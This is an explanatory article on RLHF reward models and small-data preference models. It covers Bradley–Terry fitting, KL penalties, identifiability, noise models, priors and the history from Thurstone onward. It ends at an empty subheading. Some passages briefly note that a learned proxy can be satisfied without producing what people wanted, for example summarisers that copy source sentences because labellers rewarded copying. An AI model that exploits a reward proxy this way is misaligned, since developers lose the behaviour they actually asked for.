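# Reward models trained on human comparisons, and how they relate to preference models built from little data

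## What is a reward model, and why is it trained on comparisons?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a single number. Developers train it on comparisons, each of which records which of two answers to the same prompt a person preferred. After training, the answers people prefer should mostly get the higher numbers. Developers then use these numbers to train the language model that writes the answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that received higher rewards.

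In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but most tasks people want machines to do have no score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Someone would have to write the reward as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly fits the task will often produce behaviour that satisfies the formula without being what the person wanted. Yet that person can tell a good scrambled egg at a glance. Similarly, it is easier to recognise a helpful answer to a question than to write a formula for one.

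Training a language model with rewards takes more scores than people can practically give by hand. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), each training run needed scores for two million pieces of text, but the labellers (the people who make the comparisons) made only about 5,000 choices for the simpler tasks and 60,000 for summarising articles. The reward model supplies the scores by predicting what the labellers would have preferred. It is therefore a proxy, a learned score used in place of the judgement people actually want.

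### The RLHF loop, with one prompt and two answers

The loop starts from a language model, a network that assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, given the text so far. It writes by sampling from these probabilities, one piece at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next piece across an enormous body of text. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model fluency and much factual knowledge, but no particular tendency to be useful. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. The first round usually uses prompts with good answers that people wrote. From here on, the language model is also called the *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for the system that acts, and its action is to write an answer.

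More written answers would help, but they are expensive. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, adds that qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct answer to copy, and that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Its running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on several language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One answer reads "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. The person preferred the other answer, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source.

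In RLHF, the two answers being compared normally come from the policy, which can answer the same prompt differently each time because it draws its words at random. A labeller reads both answers and picks one. The prompt, the two answers and the labeller's choice make up one comparison.

Developers usually build the reward model next from a copy of the language model, replacing the last layer, which produces probabilities for the next word, with one that produces a single number. The rest of the copy turns any text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents it. According to the survey's table, an embedding has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 in GPT-3. If the untrained reward model gives the Zuma answer 0.4 and the Ramaphosa answer 0.1, training adjusts the network so that the second score rises relative to the first. Only the difference between the scores matters,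 because the Bradley–Terry model, the formula behind the training, converts that difference into the chance that a person prefers one answer to the other. Each comparison changes the network only slightly, but over thousands of them, on many prompts, it learns what preferred answers tend to have in common and can then score answers that nobody has read.

The policy can now train without a person present. It writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the kinds of answer that score highly more likely. In textbook reinforcement learning, the reward comes from a fixed environment, such as a game. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that here the reward comes instead from the reward model, which developers first have to train on human judgments.

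A restraint completes the loop. The reward model has seen comparisons only between answers of the kind the original policy wrote, and its scores for very different text may mean little. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from where it started. In the form that Ziegler and colleagues used, the policy trains on

$$\text{training reward} = r(x,y) - \beta \left[ \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \rho(y \mid x) \right]$$

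where *r* is the reward model's score for answer *y* to prompt *x*, π is the policy, ρ is the model it started from, and β sets the price. If β is 0.1 and the policy has become twenty times as likely as the original to give some answer, that answer loses 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3 points. The average of the difference in brackets over the policy's own answers is the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler). It is zero while the two models give the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers the original would seldom have written.

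The KL penalty keeps the policy near text on which the reward model is valid, and it also preserves some variety. In one set of tasks, labellers judged only the style of a passage, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep the passage coherent and on topic. Developers can also collect new comparisons between the updated policy's answers and refit the reward model. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, this mattered for summarisation but made no clear difference to style.

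### Why comparisons and not ratings

Labellers find it harder to be consistent when they instead score each answer out of ten, though scores look like richer data and need no second answer. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially when judging the movements of simulated robots. Ziegler and colleagues report in a footnote that people in their early experiments struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when asked for a number, and that comparisons were almost as useful as numbers in synthetic tests.

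These remarks come from experience, so they are only limited evidence. Christiano and colleagues ran a controlled test of how easily a network learns from comparisons and from scores. They replaced the human labeller with a program that knew the true score, then trained one reward model on the program's comparisons and another on the scores themselves. Comparisons worked much better for the robots, probably because the size of the true scores varied so much there. On Atari video games, neither kind of data was consistently ahead. Because the program's judgments were always consistent, the test doesn't show how consistently people can produce either kind of data.

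One plausible reason people are steadier when they compare is that rating requires a labeller to apply the same private scale to hundreds of answers, and one labeller's seven may be another's five. Much of this variation cancels in a comparison. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, describes a judge of handwriting who is in a slightly more generous mood than usual, so both specimens look better than they otherwise would. The cancelling is incomplete, and Thurstone's theory starts from the fact that the same observer sometimes gives the opposite judgement when shown the same pair again.

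Comparisons leave out some information, most importantly how strongly people prefer one answer to another. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate information. Nearly everyone would prefer the corrected answer in both cases, and the data would record one win for each. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only such data can always find the model its developer would most prefer. The best model may have to do a little worse on one prompt to do much better on another, and comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't show whether that tradeoff is worthwhile.

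The share of people who hold a preference is not a reliable measure of how strong it is. In the spelling example, agreement is nearly total in both cases. Real datasets also tend to hold only one judgement for each pair of answers, so the level of agreement can't be observed. Whitfill and Slocum instead asked labellers how much they would pay to get the better answer in place of the worse one. They collected these judgements on more than 25,000 pairs, and labellers reported that naming a price added roughly 6 to 10% to the time per pair. A system trained on the prices predicted unseen prices with 56% less squared error than one trained on plain comparisons. The prices evidently contain information that the comparisons lack, though no money changed hands and the test favours the system trained on prices.

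A comparison also omits the labeller's reason for choosing an answer. The preferred answer about South Africa was more up to date than the other, but it was also longer and included cautious advice. The record does not show which of these features led the labeller to choose it, so the network has to infer that from many other comparisons. If labellers rely on a shortcut, the network will learn it too. When their summarising models began copying whole sentences from the source articles, Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were treating copied text as a quick sign of accuracy.

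### One person and fifty comparisons

The same idea works on a far smaller scale. Suppose a person has 1,000 grant applications to rank. Sorting them by comparing two at a time would take about 8,500 comparisons, even with the most efficient method. Instead, the person makes 50. From those choices, a program estimates how much weight the person gives to each of a few recorded facts about an application, such as its cost and the number of people it would help, and uses the weights to rank all 1,000. This is a *small-data preference model*, a model of the preferences of one person or a small group, fitted to tens or hundreds of comparisons.

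Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) built models like this with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that passes donated food to organisations such as food pantries. Staff, volunteers, donors and recipients each spent an hour with a web application that generated pairs of hypothetical recipients, and answered 40 to 50 questions about which of the two should get a donation. The application described every recipient by the same eight or so factors, including travel time, the neighbourhood's poverty rate and the weeks since the recipient's last donation. The researchers used the answers to fit one set of weights per participant. In a simulation, 23 of these models ranked the available recipients, out of 380 in the database, for each of 1,760 past donations, which no participant could have done by hand. A voting rule then combined the rankings for each donation.

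With so few factors, people can write a formula themselves, and Lee and colleagues had some participants try. Fifteen of them later chose between their own scoring rule and the model fitted to their comparisons, without being told which was which. Ten said the fitted model better reflected their thinking, and five chose their own rule. The margin was modest and the group small, and for many participants the fitted model was also the more recent of the two, so it may have matched their current opinions better for that reason. Still, the result suggests that comparisons are worth collecting even when people can write a formula. A reward model has to score free text, which has no such short list of factors to weight.

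Fifty comparisons is towards the low end. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) analyses a kidney allocation dataset with about 400 comparisons from each respondent, covering five features of a patient.

| | Reward model in RLHF | Small-data preference model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of comparisons | Thousands to millions | Tens to hundreds |
| Number of people | Many labellers, usually pooled | One person or a small group |
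| Features | An embedding, which the network learns from text | A short list that someone chose beforehand |
| Use of the score | Training a policy to write answers that score highly | Ranking options that already exist |

### Where the method came from

Both columns of the table come from experimental psychology. Thurstone used the inconsistency of human judgement to measure differences. The more often people put A above B, the further apart the two must lie on some underlying scale. The first comparisons were of things like the weight of small cylinders and the quality of handwriting. *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, also from 1927, applied the method to morals. Thurstone gave 266 Chicago students a list of 19 offences in all 171 possible pairs and asked which of each pair was more serious. The resulting scale implied that 83% of the students should call seduction worse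 than forgery, and 82% did. For other pairs, the scale was off by as much as 8 or 9 percentage points. Since the scale came from the same answers, this checked its consistency but did not test it on new judgements.

Thurstone also saw a problem that large reward models share. The theory described one observer judging the same pair many times, but the data came from 266 people who each judged every pair once. Thurstone considered it safe to treat the group as one observer whose judgments vary "if the group is not split in some curious way".

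Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) trace what followed in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a closely related model for chess tournaments in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it independently in 1952. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived it from a general rule for choosing among any number of options. Economists and market researchers came to use this family of models, which they called discrete choice, to study which products people buy. Researchers in other fields applied paired comparison to wine tasting, typefaces and marking schoolwork. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) treats chess ratings, discrete choice and training language models as one subject.

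Researchers in reinforcement learning were already using comparisons in the early 2010s, but on small problems, with rewards that were weighted sums of hand-coded features, much as in the food-rescue models. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a deep neural network and trained simulated robots with several hundred comparisons per task, which would still count as small data. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a pretrained language model. The Bradley–Terry form remains the most common kind of reward model, according to Lambert, whose textbook gives its training objective in one line of code.

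## How do comparisons become a numerical score?

A comparison records only which option won. To turn many comparisons into scores, a statistician assumes a formula for how often people prefer A to B given the difference between their scores, then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The usual formula, for small and large datasets alike, is the Bradley–Terry model.

### The formula

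Let each option have a score *r*, and write A ≻ B for "the person prefers A to B". The Bradley–Terry model is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

The formula is easier to handle in terms of odds. The odds that A beats B are *e* raised to the power of the gap between their scores, so each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Christiano and colleagues point out that Elo ratings in chess work the same way. The difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other, though the units differ, with 400 Elo points multiplying the odds by ten.

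### The loss, and why surprises move the scores most

If the choices are independent of each other, the probability of the whole set is the product of their separate probabilities. Statisticians call this product the likelihood, and the best-fitting scores are those that make it as large as possible. Because a product of thousands of probabilities is unmanageably small, software takes the logarithm and reverses the sign, which gives a loss to minimise:

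$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

The untrained reward model in the earlier example gave the rejected Zuma answer 0.4 and the preferred Ramaphosa answer 0.1. The gap is −0.3, so the model assigned a 43% probability to the labeller's choice, and the loss is −log 0.43, or about 0.85.

Training then needs the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each score changes. If *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made, then

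$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial\, r(\text{preferred})} = -(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial\, r(\text{rejected})} = 1-p$$

Training therefore raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same amount, in proportion to 1 − *p*. In the example, 1 − *p* is 0.57. If each step moved the scores by a tenth of that, one step would raise the Ramaphosa answer's score to 0.16 and lower the Zuma answer's to 0.34.

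| Gap before the update (preferred minus rejected) | Probability of the actual choice | Loss | Push on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 | 0.95 |

A choice to which the model gave a low probability pushes the scores about twenty times as hard as one it confidently predicted. This is mostly desirable, since a choice the model already predicted is no reason to change the scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) applied the same loss directly to a language model, using the log-probabilities of its answers relative to the starting model as the scores. In that paper's experiments, the language model could degenerate when every comparison was weighted equally. However, the weighting also means that a labeller who clicks the wrong button pushes the scores hardest where the model was most confidently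 right.

In practice, when each score is a weighted sum of features, as in the food-rescue models, a program usually adjusts the weights rather than individual scores. The gap between two options' scores is then the same weighted sum of the differences between their features, and fitting the model becomes logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose someone chooses a food pantry that is further away but in a poorer neighbourhood, and the model had given that choice a low probability. The update raises the weight on poverty and reduces the penalty for distance. Liu and colleagues write the last layer of a reward model in the same form, using the numbers in the embedding as the features.

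### Predicting a pair that nobody compared

Suppose A beats B in 8 of 10 comparisons, B beats C in 7 of 10, and nobody compares A with C. For the first pair, each of the eight wins pushes the gap up by 1 − *p* and each of the two losses pushes it down by *p*. The pushes balance when 8(1 − *p*) = 2*p*, which gives *p* = 0.8, so the fitted gap is the logarithm of the odds:

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{8}{2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39, \qquad r_B - r_C = \ln\frac{7}{3} \approx 0.85$$

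Score gaps add, so A scores 2.23 higher than C, and the model predicts that A would beat C about 90% of the time. Multiplying the odds for the two smaller gaps, 4 to 1 and 7 to 3, gives the same result, 28 to 3.

A tally of wins could not have produced this prediction. But the prediction is uncertain because it rests on only twenty choices. Even if the formula is exactly right, the usual approximation for sampling error gives a 95% interval from about 54% to 99%.

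It may not be exactly right. Suppose people now compare A with C ten times and A wins only 6. There are three win rates to match but only two gaps to adjust, and no set of scores reproduces all three. The best fit compromises:

| Pair | Observed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 80% | 67% |
| B beats C | 70% | 57% |
| A beats C | 60% | 73% |

The fit now gets every pair wrong, but it still reproduces each option's total number of wins (14, 9 and 7). *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that helps to justify this compromise. Among all the win probabilities that give the same totals, the Bradley–Terry ones have the highest entropy, which roughly means they add the least structure beyond those totals.

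Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when the preferences don't fit the formula, minimising the loss finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to them in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The fitted scores therefore depend partly on which pairs someone chose to compare. If people had compared A with C a hundred times and A had still won 60% of the time, the fitted probability for that pair would have moved closer to 60%, and the model would have fit the other two pairs less well.

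More data doesn't fix this kind of error. Pukdee and colleagues simulated one set of preferences that followed the formula and another altered to break it. With 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the first set and 6.6 for the second. The scores were converging to the same values in both cases.

### What comparisons cannot fix

Adding 5 to the scores of A, B and C changes no prediction, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. For a single list of options, statisticians simply choose one set of scores by making them sum to zero or by fixing one of them at zero.

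It matters more for a reward model, because both answers in a comparison normally respond to the same prompt. One can add a different number for every prompt,

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer and *f* any function at all, and every predicted probability stays the same. The loss stays the same too, so training has no reason to favour one *f* over another. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the best policy under a KL penalty is also unchanged. The extra *f(x)* goes to the policy whatever it answers, so it gives no reason to answer differently.

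Scores for different prompts are therefore not comparable. If a reward model gives 2.0 to a recipe and 0.5 to an explanation of tax law, the recipe is not necessarily the better answer. The network does produce a definite *f*, but labellers never judged it, and it comes from the network's starting weights and whatever the prompts share inside the network. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant spread before using them, partly because the comparisons did not determine the rewards' average level.

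Suppose we draw a dot for every option and a line between any two that someone has compared. Fang and colleagues explain that separate scores for the dots share a scale only if the lines connect them all, directly or through other dots, as when A and C connect through B. Answers to different prompts form separate groups with no lines between them. Features can have a similar problem. If the two food pantries in every question were equally far away, distance would cancel out each time, and we couldn't learn its weight from the answers.

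The comparisons also don't fix the units of the score. A gap of 1.39 means that A wins 80% of the time, which depends both on how much better A is and on how erratic the choices are. If two people have identical values but one judges twice as erratically, the careful person might pick the better of two options 88% of the time, a gap of 2, while the erratic person picks it 73% of the time, a gap of 1. From comparisons alone, you can't tell a mild preference applied carefully from a strong one applied carelessly.

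### Where the noise comes from

The Bradley–Terry formula follows from assumptions about how people choose, set out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024). Each answer has a fixed true value. Each labeller adds a personal bias to each answer's value and picks the answer with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, the formula gives the exact probability of each choice. This happens when the biases are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a lopsided bell curve.

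Thurstone gave a similar account of a single person whose judgement wavers. An 80% win rate can therefore come from one person who is fairly sure or from a group in which one in five people firmly disagrees.

Thurstone's older model assumes normally distributed noise, so it uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one. In the A, B, C example, this barely changes the predicted chance that A beats C, which is 91% instead of Bradley–Terry's 90%. When the gap in scores is large, the lower-scored option wins much less often under Thurstone's model, because the normal curve has thinner tails. If A beats B 95% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time, C beats A about once in 360 comparisons under Bradley–Terry and about once in 2,000 under Thurstone's model. Sun and colleagues attribute the preference for the logistic curve to a better empirical fit and easier mathematics.

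In both models, mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap grows. Real labellers lose concentration or misread the question even when the choice is easy. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random:

$$P(A \succ B) = 0.9\,\sigma(r_A - r_B) + 0.05$$

The constant error rate keeps the probability of every outcome at 5% or higher, which limits the effect of wrong clicks. Suppose the model scores the rejected answer 5 points higher than the chosen one. Under the plain formula, the gradient on the score difference would have a magnitude of 0.99. With the constant error rate, it is about 0.11, because a wrong click is then the more likely explanation for the choice.

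### When one score per option is not enough

Bradley–Terry scores put the options in a single order, which constrains the predicted win rates. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A's win rate against C must be at least the higher of those two rates. This property is called *strong stochastic transitivity*. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C at least 80% of the time, which is why the model could not fit a rate of 60%.

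Rock-paper-scissors is the extreme case. Each option beats one of the others and loses to the third, so the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every match, even though the winner is always certain. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, points out that human preferences can form such cycles when different qualities decide different comparisons. Suppose three answers rank, from best to worst, A, B, C for accuracy; B, C, A for clarity; and C, A, B for brevity. A labeller who follows the reasonable rule of picking whichever answer is better on more criteria will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no list of scores can represent all three preferences.

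The restriction also makes the model useful. Ten options form 45 pairs, and a model with no restrictions would have to learn 45 separate probabilities. Bradley–Terry has only nine gaps between scores to learn, so it can predict pairs it has no data on. But everything people value has to fit into one number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a safe but unhelpful answer, where the reward model has to trade one quality against the other.

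How a developer builds the data can break the assumption. Pukdee and colleagues show that the formula holds exactly if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected answers come independently from a "good" source and a "bad" source. An answer's score is then the logarithm of how many times more often the good source produces it than the bad source does. But some developers make the preferred answer by editing the rejected one, so the two are closely related. Pukdee and colleagues treat this as a warning that the formula may not suit the data.

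### Rankings and ties

Sometimes a labeller sees several answers and picks the best, or puts them all in order. The extension for this is the *Plackett–Luce model*, in which the chance of picking option *i* from a set *S* is

$$P(i \text{ from } S) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{r_j}}$$

With two options, this model is the same as Bradley–Terry. For a full ranking, it picks a winner, removes it and repeats with the rest. Using the scores from the original example, A comes first with probability 74% and B then beats C with probability 70%, so the ranking A, B, C has probability 0.74 × 0.70, or about 52%.

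The model assumes that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the standard counterexample, half of all commuters drive and half take a red bus, and then the company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The bus passengers should split between the two colours while the drivers keep driving, but the formula predicts that a third of commuters will choose each option. The same problem arises when a labeller picks the best of four answers and three of them are nearly the same. Context can matter even in a comparison of two, since a short answer may look crisp beside a rambling one and thin beside a thorough one, yet its Bradley–Terry score is the same in both comparisons.

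Developers can avoid the larger formula by splitting a ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four answers becomes six comparisons. Fang and colleagues note that these comparisons may depend on each other, so a likelihood that treats them as independent is only an approximation.

Plain Bradley–Terry also doesn't allow ties. Christiano and colleagues let people say that two clips were equally good and counted this as half a win for each, which pulls their scores together. They left out comparisons that people said they couldn't make. Statisticians have also built ties into the formula. In the Rao–Kupper model of 1967, a person declares a winner only when one option seems better by more than some threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, two options with equal scores tie about 24% of the time. Davidson's model of 1970 gives a tie its own weight, which is largest relative to the weights of the two possible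 wins when the scores are equal.

### When almost every answer appears only once

The classical theory assumes that each option appears in many comparisons. Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from different language models, fits this assumption well. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, cite 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models there, an average of more than 26,000 per model.

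In a reward model's training data, by contrast, a typical answer appears in only one comparison, so *N* answers come with only *N*/2 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each answer would take on the order of *N* log *N* comparisons. For 100,000 answers, that is over a million, but the developer has only 50,000. No comparison would connect one pair of answers to another. Within each pair, the best-fitting gap between the scores would be infinite because one answer won their only comparison. This problem also affects small datasets, and priors can prevent it. Estimating separate scores would also provide no score for an answer that nobody had compared.

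A reward model solves this problem by scoring each answer from its features, which are given by its embedding. Sun and colleagues compare this to the way sports analysts can rate a new team before its first match from facts such as its funding and players. The model learns one function from embeddings to scores, and every comparison helps to fit that function. Comparisons involving one answer can therefore affect the score of another with a similar embedding, even if no chain of comparisons connects the two.

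Sun and colleagues prove that this works in the limit. They assume that the embedding is fixed, that the true reward is a smooth function of it, and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. As the number of comparisons *n* grows, the error in the network's predicted probabilities then shrinks to zero, and so does the error in the gaps between scores. Leaving out a logarithmic factor, their bound on the error in the probabilities, measured by a form of KL divergence, falls in proportion to

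$$n^{-k/(k+d)}$$

where *d* is the length of the embedding and *k* is larger for smoother rewards.

The theorem supports the method but does not explain its success in practice. With an embedding of 4,096 numbers and *k* equal to 4, the exponent is about −0.001, and doubling the data lowers the bound by less than a tenth of one percent. Real reward models learn far faster than that, probably because people's preferences depend on a small part of what the embedding records. The assumption about the embedding also matters, because if the embedding doesn't reflect the difference between a correct date and a wrong one, no number of comparisons will teach the network to prefer the correct date.

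The compared answers also have to differ in the features that matter for the answers the model will later score. Pukdee and colleagues measured this coverage for four public datasets and fitted a linear reward model to 10,000 comparisons from each. They tested all four models on the same held-out pairs from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, using another reward model's preferences as the correct labels. The model trained on UltraFeedback predicted 82% of the pairs correctly. Two datasets that emphasise safety covered the test pairs poorly, and their models reached 74% and 75%. The fourth dataset, SHP, had the best coverage of all but smaller gaps between its scores, and its model reached 78%.

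### Whether the order is enough

Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model doesn't need accurate probabilities. If a developer generates 500 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, only the order of the scores matters. Any change that preserves this order, such as squaring every positive score, leaves the choice the same.

A simpler method splits each comparison into two separate examples, one answer labeled "won" and the other "lost", and trains any ordinary classifier to predict the label. The predicted log-odds of winning are the answer's score. Because the examples don't record which answers were compared with each other, the classifier estimates the chance that an answer beats a typical opponent. This method can use standard tools such as decision trees, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss needs a model that scores both answers and trains on the difference.

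Sun and colleagues carried out more than 12,000 training runs with six language models and two datasets, using each reward model to pick the best of 500 answers. The classifiers generally picked better answers than the Bradley–Terry models, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. A *gold reward model*, which the researchers treated as the true preference, made the comparisons instead of people, with random errors added, and also scored the results. The experiment shows that classifiers are a serious alternative to Bradley–Terry, but human errors may not follow the simulated pattern.

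The argument from order also doesn't carry over fully to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. There, as Rafailov and colleagues show, the ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\rho(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where ρ is the starting model and β the price of moving away from it. Suppose three answers start out equally likely, β is 1, and their scores are 0, 1 and 2. The ideal policy gives them 9%, 24% and 67%. Change the top score from 2 to 5, which keeps the order, and the best answer gets 98%. Developers can offset a uniform stretching of the scores by changing β, but not an uneven one like this.

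Sun and colleagues also question whether the two answers in a comparison need to share a prompt, since the formula doesn't require it. When they randomly paired answers to different prompts, the resulting reward models picked better answers than those trained on ordinary pairs. This is probably because two answers from the same language model to the same prompt are often about equally good, which makes the labels noisy. The benefit was greatest when they deliberately paired answers of similar quality, and it shrank when they paired the best of ten answers with the worst.

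Such comparisons would also link the islands and put different prompts on one scale. But the gold model could label them easily because it already had a number for every answer. A person would have to decide whether a good recipe is better than a fair explanation of tax law, and the experiment did not test how consistently people can do that.

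## How is a preference model fitted to tens or hundreds of comparisons?

Scoring options by their features lets a model predict pairs that nobody compared, but the plain Bradley–Terry fit can still fail when there is little data. Suppose a person compares five pairs of grant applications that differ only in whether the applicant is local, and picks the local applicant every time. The model has one weight to fit, *w*, and gives each of these choices a probability of σ(*w*). The loss, −5 log σ(*w*), keeps falling as *w* grows, so the best fit is infinite. The predicted chance that the person picks the local applicant is 95% at *w* = 3 and 99.995% at *w* = 10, and it approaches 100% as *w* grows, even though five choices are weak evidence that the person would always choose this way.

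The same thing happens whenever some set of weights predicts every recorded choice correctly, which is common in small datasets. With twenty comparisons and ten features that vary freely, such weights exist half the time even if the person chose by tossing a coin.

### What a prior adds

The usual repair is a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes which weights are plausible before anyone looks at the choices. A common one is the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). It puts *w* between about −2 and 2 with 95% probability, so the chance of a local win probably lies between 12% and 88%. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, and the most probable weight after *n* unanimous choices minimises

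$$\text{loss} = -n \log \sigma(w) + \frac{w^2}{2}$$

The second term comes from the prior and penalises large weights. Adding a penalty of this kind is called *regularisation*. At the minimum, the derivative is zero, which gives

$$n\,\big(1-\sigma(w)\big) = w$$

Each comparison contributes 1 − *p* to the left side, which pushes the estimate away from zero. The right side is the prior's pull back towards zero. The solution is finite for any number of comparisons.

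| Unanimous comparisons | Weight and prediction with prior N(0,1) | Weight and prediction with standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40, or 60% | 1.04, or 74% |
| 5 | 1.18, or 76% | 2.13, or 89% |
| 50 | 2.8, or 94% | 3.9, or 98% |

Doubling the prior's standard deviation changes the prediction by 13 percentage points after five comparisons but by only 4 after fifty. So with very little data, the prediction depends a good deal on the prior. The prior's effect also depends on the units of each feature. Recording distance in metres instead of kilometres makes the corresponding weight a thousand times smaller, so the same prior barely affects it. Developers therefore usually divide each feature by its standard deviation before fitting.

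The prior also makes it possible to estimate how uncertain the weight is. The *Laplace approximation* replaces the exact distribution of plausible weights with a bell curve centred on the best fit. A sharply curved loss gives a narrow bell curve, because moving away from the best weight quickly makes the choices less probable. The standard deviation is one over the square root of the curvature, which here is 1 + *n*σ(*w*)(1 − σ(*w*)). With the N(0,1) prior, a 95% interval for the chance of a local win runs from about 44% to 93% after five choices, and from 86% to 98% after fifty.

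### Weighing features that someone chose

The simplest model for several features is *linear utility*, the same weighted sum as in the food-rescue models:

$$u(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d$$

Market researchers fit such models in *conjoint analysis*, which asks people to choose between made-up products that differ in several attributes. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) uses several such datasets. In one, bank customers each made 14 to 17 choices between two credit-card offers with different interest rates, annual fees and other terms. In another, American car buyers made 15 choices apiece, each among three vehicles.

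If price is one of the features, the weights of the other features can be converted into dollars. Suppose a buyer's weight is −0.4 for each extra thousand dollars and +1.2 for a hybrid engine. The hybrid engine is then worth 1.2 / 0.4 = 3 thousand dollars to that buyer. Comparisons alone can't separate strong preferences from careful choices, but carelessness shrinks all of a buyer's weights by the same factor, so it doesn't change this ratio.

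Early robot-learning research used linear models too, and Christiano and colleagues describe two examples from 2012. Riad Akrour's group assumed that the reward was linear in hand-coded features of the robot's behaviour. Aaron Wilson's group assumed that it depended on the distance from an unknown ideal policy, itself linear in such features, and inferred that policy by Bayesian methods. The approach remains useful where data are hard to collect. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) argues for learning rewards from comparisons because people often can't demonstrate a task well with a robot that is hard to steer or has too many joints to control at once.

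A prior centred on zero doesn't assume which way any preference runs, so before a person's first choice, the model rates a cheaper car as no more likely to be chosen than an identical, more expensive one. Other people's choices can supply a better centre. In a *hierarchical Bayes* model, each person's weights are a draw from a bell curve that describes the population. The statistician estimates the curve's centre and spread from people who have already answered, then uses the curve as the prior for the next person. The curve also describes which weights tend to go together, so evidence about one weight can shift the estimate of another.

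Fitting a prior to other people's choices requires a survey on the same kind of choice. Arcanjo and colleagues tried using a language model instead. For a study of Swiss travellers, they described a traveller to the model, asked how many francs that person would pay to save an hour, and converted the answer into weights. They did the same for six other datasets, with questions to suit each, and tested the resulting priors on 100 people per dataset. For American car buyers choosing among three vehicles, the zero-centred prior predicted 34% of choices correctly without using any of that buyer's own choices as data. The language model's prior predicted 52%, and a prior fitted to other buyers predicted 64%.

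On a score that penalizes confident mistakes, the language model's prior did about as well as a survey of 6 to 40 people. Most of its value came from general knowledge about the kind of choice, and personal details added little on most datasets. On three of the seven datasets, the prior was no longer more accurate than the zero-centred prior after a single real choice. The language model was also badly overconfident. In tests on the Swiss data, the researchers had to widen its ranges about sixteenfold before the prior learned from new choices as fast as one with a fixed, broad spread.

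A linear utility function is easy to fit because its loss has a single minimum, which a laptop finds almost at once. It is also easy to inspect, since a person can point to any weight they disagree with. But someone has to choose the features, and each feature can only have a linear effect on the score.

### When people simplify a feature before weighing it

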